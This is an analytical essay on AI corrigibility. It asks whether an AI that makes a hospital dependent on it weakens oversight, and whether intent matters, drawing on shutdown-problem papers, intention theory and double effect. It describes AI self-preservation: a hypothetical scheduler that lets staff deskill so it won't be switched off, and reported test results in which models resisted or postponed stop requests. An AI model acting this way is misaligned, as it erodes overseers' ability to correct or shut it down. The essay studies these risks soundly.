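# Deliberate and side-effect dependence on AI: does intent matter for corrigibility?

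## Corrigibility and the cost of switching off a useful AI

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its overseers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Its overseers are whoever has the authority to do this, such as the company that trained the system or the organisation that runs it. Researchers value corrigibility because nobody expects to specify a complex system's goals perfectly at the first attempt, and a mistake does less damage while people can still stop the system and repair it. Ordinary software, such as a word processor, is corrigible by default because it has no plans that closing it would interrupt. Corrigibility becomes harder to ensure when a system can foresee a correction and has some reason to avoid it.

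Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the idea its standard form. They set out four things that a corrigible agent must do at the least:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
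4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

An agent violates the ban on manipulation by attempting to manipulate people, but it can violate the requirement to preserve an ability without meaning to, if its actions leave people without that ability.

AI companies have since taken up the term. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks them not to undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down" AI systems. Corrigibility in this sense requires much less than obedience. A model may object openly and strongly to a correction, and may decline to take part in a project it finds abhorrent, but it must not resist the correction by lying, sabotage or escape.

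### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave the example of a robot built to play good chess, which ought to try to stay on because it can't play while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) makes the same point by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else, so neither machine needs to fear death or value its existence for its own sake.

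Soares and colleagues worked the argument out for an agent that maximises an expected score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent expects a score of 10 if it keeps working and 2 if its programmers press the shutdown button, and that there is a 50% chance they will press it. Its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Now suppose the agent can try to persuade the programmers not to press the button, which lowers its score for working to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. Its expected score becomes 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it does better by interfering. Raising the score for shutdown does not straightforwardly fix this, because an agent that scores more when off than when on has a reason to get the button pressed.

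The same reasoning applies to corrections less drastic than shutdown. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI that cares only about filling the world with titanium cubes. If its developers gave it a different goal, there would be fewer cubes, so its current goal gives it a reason to stop them.

Researchers dispute how well the instrumental argument predicts what real systems will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people prefer, and that staying on can serve one goal while violating another. Even if an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, we can't conclude that it is likely to do so without knowing its goals and how it weighs them. *The Off-Switch Game* describes an agent with a positive reason to leave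 its switch alone. The agent wants to do what is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is, so it treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that continuing would have been a mistake. The result holds only if the person is not too irrational, and Soares and colleagues had already warned that uncertainty about goals is not enough in general. An AI that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drug does so best, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved theorems suggesting that agents which meet some harmless-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so has drawbacks. The instrumental argument therefore establishes a default pressure to avoid shutdown, which particular goals or training may cancel.

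Tests on current models fit that modest reading. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work and gave the models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. Across seven models and 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on a set of software tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. No model complied in every scenario. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weights model, had the highest overall failure rate on any one set, at 11.7% on the command-line tasks. It also failed to comply with 18.2% of the direct requests to stop in the developer conversations.

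Some of the failures look like Russell's coffee machine on a small scale. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the setting, the model put the task ahead of the order to stop. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair. In many other responses, the model doubted that the request was authentic, though a model's stated reason may not be its real one. Any such test measures only how a system responds once an overseer has given the order, so a system that made the order very unlikely to be given could pass every trial.

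### Lost benefit and worsened fallback

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, identified a way to do exactly that. Their imagined agent shuts down whenever a person tells it to, and it makes sure that the person is in a position to ask for shutdown when shutdown would be better. It can still avoid being turned off by making itself indispensable. If shutdown would do serious harm, then a well-informed person will not request it, and the agent never has to disobey. (They close the loophole with a further condition, which they call caution: switching the AI off must never leave people below a neutral level in expectation.)

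The shutdown cost is the value to people of leaving the AI on minus the value to them of switching it off. When this cost is substantial, people are dependent on the AI, however that dependence came about.

A hypothetical hospital buys an AI to schedule its staff, operating theatres and beds. Its performance is measured in arbitrary units, with 0 being how well it ran before the AI arrived. In year 1 the AI works well, and the hospital is at +10 with the AI on. The clerks who used to draw up the rotas are still there and the old scheduling software still runs, so switching the AI off would return the hospital to 0, a shutdown cost of 10.

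By year 3 the AI has improved a little, and the hospital is at +12 with it on. Meanwhile, some of the clerks have left, the rest are out of practice, and the old software is gone. If the administrators switched the AI off now, shifts would go unfilled and operations would be cancelled. The hospital would drop to −8, well below where it was before it bought the system, so the shutdown cost is 12 − (−8) = 20.

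That total has two parts, divided at the pre-AI level:

shutdown cost = (value on − pre-AI level) + (pre-AI level − value off)

The first bracket is the lost benefit, or what the AI adds above the level people had before it. The second is the worsened fallback, or how much worse off people would now be without the AI than they were before it came.

| | AI on | AI off | Shutdown cost | Lost benefit | Worsened fallback |
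|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | +10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Year 3 | +12 | −8 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The hospital would now lose twice as much by switching off the AI, 20 points instead of 10. Two of the ten extra points come from the AI getting better at its job, and the other eight come from damage to the hospital's ability to manage without it.

A higher shutdown cost weakens oversight. Suppose the administrators suspect a hidden fault in the AI that, if real, will do harm worth 100 unless they switch the system off. Switching off prevents the harm but incurs the shutdown cost, which is 10 in year 1 and 20 in year 3. They should therefore switch off in year 1 if they think the fault is more than 10% likely, but in year 3 only if they think it is more than 20% likely. A suspicion between those figures would lead to a shutdown in year 1 but not in year 3, even though the switch works just as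 well. Leaving the AI on in year 3 is the right decision given the administrators' position, but that position is worse than it was in year 1.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the same condition without the arithmetic. An organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find intervention harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. They think this is avoidable, since independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed changeover procedures all make an interruption less disruptive. In the hospital's case, such measures would act mainly on the −8 and could bring it closer to 0 without changing the benefit.

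The hospital is invented, but its circumstances are close to real ones. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health-system technology leaders now design the means of turning an AI tool off before they launch it. Ireland's first national guidance on AI in health and social care warns that overreliance could deskill staff, according to The Irish Times' *Overreliance on AI risks ‘deskilling’ health sector staff, report warns* (2026). *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The year 3 hospital has a kill switch, but it lacks a workforce that can cope after someone uses it.

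### Two schedulers with the same record

Nothing so far explains why the scheduling AI let the hospital's fallback decay. Two versions of it could run in identical hospitals. Both take over the awkward cases that clerks used to settle by hand, and both move the rota data into a format that the old software cannot read. Neither lies to anyone or interferes with its off switch, and both would stop at once if told to. Their actions are identical, and so are the results: +10 and 0 in year 1, +12 and −8 in year 3.

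The time-saving scheduler does all this because doing everything itself is quicker. It can settle an awkward case in a second, whereas handing the case to a clerk takes twenty minutes. It may well predict that the clerks will lose their skills, but that prediction doesn't affect its choice.

The self-preserving scheduler takes the same steps because it wants to be kept running. It lets the clerks' skills and the old software lapse because it has worked out that a hospital that cannot draw up a rota without it will not switch it off. Its final goal could be innocent. It might want to stay on only to keep producing good rotas, much as Omohundro's robot would want to stay on to play chess.

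The administrators in the two hospitals face the same cost of 20 if they switch off their scheduler, and they will put up with the same level of suspicion before they do. If corrigibility is worth having because it keeps correction possible, it is hard to see why they should care which scheduler they have. There is still an obvious case for saying that only the self-preserving scheduler fails to be corrigible. It is working against its overseers' power to stop it, though by a gentler method than disabling the switch, while the time-saving scheduler is doing the job the hospital bought it to do.

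Either answer has an uncomfortable consequence if applied without qualification. If every increase in what people would lose by switching off an AI counts as a failure, whatever the reason for it, then the scheduler had already failed in year 1, when it had only made the hospital run better. Any AI that helps people gives them something to lose by switching it off, so no helpful AI would be corrigible. Few people would accept that standard. Anthropic tells its models that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as that of someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it.

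Suppose instead that only intended increases count. The time-saving scheduler then has no violations in year 3, and it would still have none if the fallback kept falling to −80. The hospital could reach a point at which no realistic suspicion would justify a shutdown, without anyone having broken a rule. Dependence can grow even around an AI that aims to shut itself down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers a very powerful AI with this as its top objective. It fails to shut itself down for a long time and meanwhile helps people with many things, until they depend on it to an extreme and possibly existential degree. Because the AI never aimed to keep running, it would not violate a standard that forbade only deliberate entrenchment, even on the day it finally succeeded in turning itself off.

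## When dependence is intended and when it is a side effect

The two schedulers leave their hospitals in the same condition and differ only in why they do so. Three terms describe the difference. An agent's end is what it is ultimately trying to achieve. A means is something it brings about to help it reach a further goal. A foreseen side effect is a result it expects but that is not part of its reason for acting. Both schedulers may have good rotas as their end. The clerks' loss of skill is a means to that end for the self-preserving scheduler and a foreseen side effect for the time-saving one.

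The philosopher Michael Bratman illustrated the distinction with two bomber pilots who both want to weaken an enemy country (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*). Terror Bomber attacks a school because killing the children will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that the bombs will also destroy the school next door. He has worried about the children and counted their deaths as a serious reason against the attack, but killing them does nothing for his plan. So an agent can foresee a harm, and even weigh it carefully, without using it as a means. Bratman added that one can accept this psychological difference without thinking that it matters much morally.

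### What an intention does

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that the distinction makes a difference to how an agent behaves, because what an agent intends guides its further planning. His example is a runner who intends to run a marathon and expects to wear down his sneakers along the way. The runner gives no thought to how to wear them down. But if he also intends to reach the track by 9 a.m., as a means to running the race, he will work out how to get there.

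Unlike desires, intentions also have to be consistent with one another. A person can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but can't rationally intend both. An agent also adjusts its actions to achieve what it is trying to do. A player guiding a missile in a video game watches the target, corrects the aim and stops on seeing a hit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out Bratman's later planning theory, which describes intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes". An agent tends to keep them without reconsidering them, and it reasons from them about what to do next.

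The two schedulers would therefore behave differently if their circumstances changed. If the administrators hired a new clerk who quickly learned to draw up rotas by hand, her skill would threaten the self-preserving scheduler's plan, and it might look for another way to keep the hospital reliant on it, such as steering the awkward cases away from her. The time-saving scheduler would have no reason to do this, or to object if someone offered to train all the clerks without slowing the work down. The self-preserving scheduler would have to reject that offer or give up its plan.

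People can do something intentionally without intending it, so everyday talk is a poor guide here. If the runner's sneakers are a family heirloom, and he notices during the race that he is ruining them, Bratman thinks he may well be ruining them intentionally, though he never intended to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern carries on after learning that the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he does not intend their deaths. A clerk who complained that the time-saving scheduler had deskilled her intentionally might be right in this sense, but it would not follow that her loss of skill was a means to anything.

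### The guarantee test

Bratman's signs of intention show up over time, as an agent plans and adjusts, so they are hard to apply to an AI that makes a single choice or whose planning looks nothing like a person's. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that needs only the agent's options and how good each is for it. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if a different action would become just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed under it. For example, someone who waters her plants so that they will grow would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

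In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start it for the money even if the car were certain to be destroyed whatever he did, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

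Another example is a robot that, to fetch coffee, must acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could leave it out of its plan. It therefore intends all of them, including resisting shutdown, even though its only goal is coffee. Likewise, an AI that makes people dependent on it to avoid being switched off intends their dependence.

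The test also distinguishes what an agent intended from what it was trying to influence. A robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it, and the patient dies. The robot was trying to influence whether the patient lived, but it did not intend the death, because guaranteeing death without surgery would not make the option of not operating any more attractive.

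Ward and colleagues make the test precise with a causal model, which consists of the agent's decision, the other variables that matter, equations for how each depends on the others, and a probability for each way that chance can turn out. They call one complete way for chance to turn out a setting. A policy is a rule for what the agent does given what it observes. The definition then works as follows:

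1. Take the policy π that the agent followed, and a reference set of other policies it could have followed instead.
2. Choose some outcomes of π, and the settings in which to guarantee them.
3. Take an alternative policy π′ from the reference set. Work out its expected utility with the chosen outcomes held, in the chosen settings, at the values that π would have given them.
4. The agent intended those outcomes in those settings if π′ now does at least as well as π, and if no smaller selection of outcomes or settings would have had this effect.

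Written as a condition, step 4 requires that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with the chosen outcomes guaranteed

and that the selection is minimal. Without minimality, almost anything could count as intended. Guaranteeing Bob both the insurance and the destruction of Alice's car would remove his reason to start the fire, but the car contributes nothing to this, and the definition excludes it. The definition works with sets of outcomes because an agent may have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone.

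Minimality also applies to settings. In another of their examples, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal gets lost and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause the sinking, even if the spy wanted it. Similarly, a scheduler that sets out to make a hospital dependent on it does not intentionally cause the part of the dependence that comes from losing a clerk who was about to retire anyway.

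### Two versions of a hospital AI

A simplified hospital AI can either do all the work itself (D), which leaves the staff dependent on it, or train the staff alongside its work (T), which does not. Its utility is the amount of work it gets done, in units unrelated to the earlier measure of the hospital's performance.

Version A cares only about this year's output. Doing everything itself (D) yields 100 and training the staff (T) yields 90, because training takes time, so it chooses D. If the staff were guaranteed to end up dependent even after training, T would still yield 90 and Version A would still prefer D, so dependence is a side effect. By the same test, output is its reason for choosing D, because T would be as good as D if it were guaranteed to yield 100.

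Version B cares about output over two years. Training costs it nothing, so it produces 100 a year under either action, but only for as long as the hospital keeps it on. The chance of being kept on for the second year is 0.9 if the staff are dependent and 0.5 if they are not. Its expected utilities are

D: 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190

T: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

T with dependence guaranteed: 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190

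Version B also chooses D. For this version, T is 40 worse than D, but it would be just as good if dependence were certain either way. Version B therefore intends dependence, as a means to a second year of work.

| | D | T | T with dependence guaranteed | Dependence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 100 | 90 | 90 | a side effect |
| Version B | 190 | 150 | 190 | intended as a means |

Version B's utility includes no term for dependence or for staying switched on. Version B differs from version A in that it looks a year further ahead and its future depends on what the staff can do without it. Motives would be more mixed in most real cases than in these two. If training also reduced version B's output, for example, it would have two motives for choosing D.

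Suppose that the hospital's decision depends on which of ten equally likely circumstances arises. In the first five, it keeps the AI on whether or not the staff are dependent. In the next four, it keeps the AI on only if they are dependent, and in the tenth, it doesn't keep the AI on either way. Guaranteeing dependence in the middle four is enough to raise T to 190, while guaranteeing it in only three of them would give 180. Strictly, then, version B intentionally causes dependence in the four circumstances where dependence determines whether it stays.

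The verdicts also depend on the alternative chosen for comparison. When D is compared with T, version B's first-year output is no part of its reason for choosing D, since it gets 100 in that year under both actions. When D is compared with doing nothing, the output of both years is part of its reason. Ward and colleagues took the idea of a reference set from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), which shows the same effect with a choice of jobs. A man can take a job that will impress his girlfriend or one that will please his parents, each paying $1,000, and he takes the first. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. The question about the hospital AI largely settles which comparison to use, which leaves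 little room to pick one for the verdict it gives. People who want to know why the AI left the staff untrained should compare what it did with training them.

### Having an incentive and acting on it

It is easier to work out what an AI stands to gain from dependence than to establish why it acted. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this potential gain as an instrumental control incentive. Suppose an agent could choose how its decision affects one variable, separately from everything else the decision affects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if the choice would change its expected utility, whichever optimal policy it was following.

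If version B still takes action D but the staff end up as T would have left them, its expected utility falls from 190 to 150, so under the definition it has an incentive to control dependence. Version A's expected utility stays at 100 under the same change, so it has no such incentive. This is the right result even though version A makes the staff dependent every time it acts optimally, because Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude the side effects of an optimal policy from their definition.

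They also proved that a diagram can settle whether such an incentive is possible. Draw an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. An incentive to control a variable is possible exactly when some chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its utility. For version B there is such a chain:

action → dependence → kept on → second-year output → utility

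For version A, an arrow runs from action to dependence and stops there, since nothing that version A values lies beyond it.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. Designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's actual opinions would then no longer affect the reward.

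The criterion is more useful for ruling incentives out than for finding them. An incentive requires a chain, but a chain creates an incentive only for some numbers. If the hospital had a 0.7 chance of keeping version B whether or not its staff were dependent, there would be no incentive, even if the diagram still included the arrow. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, a limitation that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Its arrows would be the same if dependence raised the chance of renewal only from 0.5 to 0.51.

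Ward and colleagues proved that intention has the same graphical condition as an incentive. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain runs from its decision through the relevant variable to its utility, and any diagram with such a chain can be given numerical values that make the outcome intended. A designer who removes every such chain through dependence therefore removes both the incentive and the possibility of intent, if the diagram is right.

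Even when the chain is there, an AI can have an incentive to control dependence without intending any. If training the staff in version B raises output to 130 a year, perhaps because trained staff catch the AI's mistakes, T is worth 130 + 0.5 × 130 = 195. D is still worth 190, so the AI trains the staff. It would still gain from their dependence, since T would be worth 247 if they somehow ended up dependent anyway. The AI therefore has a large incentive to control dependence, but it neither creates nor intends any. Its designers can infer from the incentive that the AI is under some pressure towards dependence, which the extra output from training outweighs in this case.

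An AI can also fail to pursue an incentive because it has not learned how. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) list limited data, insufficient training and low capacity among the possible causes. They use intent to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives, and they attribute intent only to systems whose behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about some objective. They also point out that longer horizons create more opportunities, since a recommender cannot get someone addicted in a single step but might over many. Versions A and B differ in their horizons. A designer who lengthened an AI's horizon to make it plan better could therefore turn dependence from a side effect into a means without mentioning dependence.

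### What the agent believes

All these calculations use the agent's own beliefs about the world. Ward and colleagues explain why with an old example from the philosophy of action. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill anyone by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was.

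An AI could be in Louis's position when it comes to dependence. Suppose it cares about two years of output and wrongly believes the hospital has already committed to the second year. Training would reduce first-year output by 10 units, so the AI expects 200 from D and 190 from T. Guaranteeing dependence would leave T at 190, so dependence is a side effect. If the hospital later keeps the AI because the staff depend on it, the AI will have secured its position without meaning to. Conversely, Version B would still intend dependence if its estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 were wrong and the administrators had always planned to renew. We therefore can't tell from an AI's intent how far it has actually weakened its overseers' position.

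Ward and colleagues' correction to the earlier definition also concerns beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first used much the same counterfactual comparison to identify which variables an agent was trying to affect. They then said that the agent intends the best values of those variables that it considers possible given its action. Under this definition, a surgeon who operates on a cancer patient who then dies still intended a cure, because the surgeon was trying to affect whether the patient lived and a cure was the best possible result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed that the definition works somewhat less well when success is unlikely. It sounds odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, and they suggested that "hopes" may be the better word. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, objected that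 an intended outcome may be merely good enough rather than the best available. He also found that when a man blows up his own plane for the insurance, their definition does not count the deaths as intended. Criminal law covers such cases with a separate category, oblique intent.

Ward and colleagues found a deeper fault in the earlier definition, which is that the best possible outcome may be one the agent cannot influence. They describe a recommender whose goal is to keep a user watching. It can achieve this by showing addictive videos, but the best result for it would be for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. The earlier definition gets intent backwards here, because it counts the watching as intended when the user has fallen asleep but not when the videos are holding the user's attention.

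The same thing could happen at the hospital. Suppose a national shortage of clerks, which version B cannot bring about, might make the hospital totally dependent and renewal certain. Total dependence would be the best outcome for version B. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, version B would then intend to cause total dependence, which is beyond its power, but not the ordinary dependence it produces by choosing D. Ward and colleagues avoid this by looking for the outcomes that gave the agent its reason for acting, rather than the best ones. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome within its own model of the world, so no agent intentionally causes something it believes it cannot affect.

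A definition of intent based on beliefs is hard to apply because nobody can simply read off an AI's model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, which they have tried out on language models. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone else makes that outcome certain, subject to the same minimality conditions as before. An observer can apply this without knowing the agent's utility. The two definitions agree if the agent maximises expected utility however the environment changes, and if it departs from the alternative policy only when it gains strictly more. Version B shows why the second condition is needed. Once dependence is certain, D and T are worth 190 each, so an AI that is indifferent between them may continue with D. An observer who saw no change would wrongly conclude that the AI had never intended dependence.

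## What double-effect reasoning says about dependence

Bratman thought one could accept the difference between means and side effects without giving it much moral weight, but the principle of double effect gives it a great deal. Under this principle, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The principle seems to favour the time-saving scheduler over the self-preserving one, so one might use it to defend the view that an AI undermines oversight only when it deliberately makes switching it off disruptive.

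### From self-defence to four conditions

The principle goes back to Thomas Aquinas, the 13th-century theologian. In the *Summa Theologica* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, he disagreed with Augustine's view that a private person may not kill even in self-defence. He argued that one act can have two effects and the agent may intend only one of them. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". But the defence becomes unlawful if he uses more force than he needs. In the next article, Aquinas added that someone who accidentally kills a person during lawful work is guiltless only if he took enough care to avoid it.

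Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas meant what later writers took him to mean. On one reading, he used "intend" only for a person's ultimate aim, so he would have let the defender kill deliberately as a means of staying alive. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, rejected this reading because Aquinas also describes officials who intend a killing for the sake of the common good, which is a case of intending a means. Mangan's own wording of the principle, from 1949, is still in use. A person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

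1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Philosophers usually illustrate the principle with two bombers. Bratman's pilots attack different buildings, but in McMahan's (2009) *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, the two act identically. Each is fighting a just war and bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital, destroying both buildings and bringing about victory. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber hits the facility only because the explosion will also destroy the hospital, and he expects the children's deaths to frighten the enemy into surrender. Double effect permits the tactical bombing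 if the military gain is important enough, but forbids the terror bombing.

### Applying the conditions to the hospital AI

Both schedulers meet the condition on the action itself, because settling awkward rota cases and moving data into a new format are ordinary parts of the job. A scheduler that lied to the clerks, or deleted the old software against instructions, would fail it whatever its reasons.

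The conditions on intention and means separate the two, since the clerks' loss of skill is a means only for the self-preserving scheduler. That scheduler's innocent final aim does not save it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect warns against thinking that a good aim, proportion and regret are enough, because the principle can still forbid a harm that serves as the agent's means. (It is not always clear which harms do, and the problem of harms that lie very close to the means led the philosopher Warren Quinn to revise the principle.)

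Whether the harm is proportionate to the benefit is harder to judge. By year 3 the hospital had gained 2 points with the AI on and lost 8 with it off. Whether this was a good trade depends on how often the administrators will have reason to switch the AI off. The table shows the value of their better option at three levels of suspicion about the hidden fault in the earlier example, which would do harm worth 100.

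| Chance that the fault is real | Year 1 | Year 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | leave on: 10 − 5 = 5 | leave on: 12 − 5 = 7 | +2 |
| 15% | switch off: 0 | leave on: 12 − 15 = −3 | −3 |
| 30% | switch off: 0 | switch off: −8 | −8 |

If the administrators will face a suspicion of 30% with probability *r*, and 5% otherwise, the expected change is 2(1 − *r*) − 8*r*, or 2 − 10*r*, so the dependence is worth it on this count only if *r* is below 20%. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), which adapts the principle for autonomous systems, is stricter and requires the benefits to outweigh the harm by a significant amount.

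An AI that applies this condition to itself has to estimate *r*. If it is confident that it has no faults, it may expect its overseers to have little reason to suspect it, and so judge almost any amount of dependence to be proportionate. That confidence can be mistaken, which is part of the reason for having oversight.

### What an agent owes for its side effects

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Doctrine of Double Effect*, states that calling a harm a side effect is never enough to justify it. For example, a doctor can't justify treating kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that she aims only to relieve the pain. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the principle adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. In 1977, the political theorist Michael Walzer went further, arguing that agents who foresee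 that they will cause harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm.

Walzer's condition changes what the time-saving scheduler should do. If it could keep the clerks in practice by passing them a quarter of the awkward cases, at twenty minutes a case, the hospital would be at +11 instead of +12 with the AI on, but at −1 instead of −8 with it off. Shutting the AI down would then lose the hospital 12 points rather than 20. The Catholic formula doesn't clearly require the scheduler to pass on these cases, because the hospital would lose a little of the good effect. Walzer's condition does seem to require it, because giving up one point would avoid most of the damage. It would not require the clerks to draw up every rota by hand, because that would eliminate the benefit.

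Walzer's condition could require sharing the cases even when keeping them all has the higher expected value. On the figures above, sharing has an expected value of 6(1 − *r*) − *r* and keeping them all has an expected value of 7(1 − *r*) − 8*r*, so sharing is better only if *r* is above 12.5%. But a pilot who flies lower to spare civilians takes the extra risk himself, whereas the hospital would give up some benefit for its own protection. That is a reason for the scheduler to put the choice to the administrators instead of making it for them.

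To do so, it would have to tell them what was happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions and, where circumstances permit, to warn civilians, yet the tactical bomber in philosophers' examples never seems to have a duty to warn anyone. The equivalent at the hospital would be to report, while there was still time to retrain the clerks, that they were getting out of practice. If the time-saving scheduler foresaw the damage, said nothing and kept every case because that was quicker, then double effect with Walzer's condition counts against it too.

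### The argument for "only"

Someone who wants to hold AI systems responsible for intended dependence alone could put double effect to work like this:

1. Raising the shutdown cost is a bad effect, because it weakens overseers' ability to correct the AI.
2. An AI may cause a bad effect as a side effect of good work, though not as a means.
3. If an AI raises the shutdown cost, but not as a means of avoiding shutdown, then the increase is a side effect of good work.
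4. An AI undermines oversight only if it weakens its overseers' ability to correct it in a way that it may not.
5. Therefore, raising the shutdown cost undermines oversight only when it is a means of avoiding shutdown.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to challenge. Premise 2 misstates double effect by leaving out proportion and the duty to limit the harm. The accurate version is that an AI may *sometimes* cause a bad effect as a side effect. With that correction, the conclusion no longer follows, because an AI would not be permitted to create dependence that was out of proportion to the good it did or that it could easily have reduced.

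Premise 3 assumes that dependence is useful to an AI only for avoiding shutdown. But an AI might make a hospital dependent on it so that the administrators would give it a bigger budget or stop questioning its recommendations. It would then be using the harm as a means, so double effect would count against it even if it didn't care whether anyone switched it off.

Premise 4 treats a question about what happens to oversight as a question about what the AI is allowed to do. A fire crew may be right to cut the power to a burning building, but any alarms that run on that power will still stop working. How plausible the premise seems depends on how one defines corrigibility. Thorstad contrasts the original demand of Soares and colleagues, that an agent preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down, with Thornley's later one, that it not *try* to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed.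 Premise 4 fits Thornley's wording far better.

Double effect also doesn't fully support the converse claim that dependence created as a means always undermines oversight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often permissibly cause harm as a means to a good end, as when surgeons amputate a limb to save a life. The hospital's administrators might tell the AI to retire the old software so that the clerks will stop keeping duplicate records. The AI would be making the hospital more dependent as a means to an orderly changeover, but it would be following its overseers' instructions.

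### Whether a higher shutdown cost is a harm

Without Premise 1, double effect wouldn't apply, because the principle concerns only bad effects. In its discussion of end-of-life care, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor and patient who agree that an earlier death would be good for the patient. Double effect doesn't apply to their case because they regard the death as a benefit.

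Much of what people would lose by shutting down the AI is the benefit it provides. In year 1 that was all they would have lost, so nobody was worse off and there was no harm to justify under double effect. This would be true even if the AI had done excellent work only to be kept on, like an employee who works hard to keep her job.

Premise 1 is true of the worsened fallback but doubtful for lost benefit, at least when people understand the risks they are running. Lost benefit may also make people slower to switch an AI off, but in year 1 the administrators could still return to 0 whenever they liked, so they were at least as well off as before the AI arrived, however suspicious they were. By year 3 this was no longer true. At 30% suspicion, the best they could do was −8.

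People can also welcome a worsened fallback. A hospital might be glad to stop paying for clerks and old software, and might knowingly accept the risk. Its consent matters, but the AI can't assume it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the assumption that a dying patient would welcome an earlier death as unduly paternalistic, because it ignores the patient's say. It also notes that consent doesn't fit naturally into weighing harms and benefits. A rule about dependence would need to include a separate check on whether the people affected had agreed to the dependence.

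### Thomson's and Scanlon's objection

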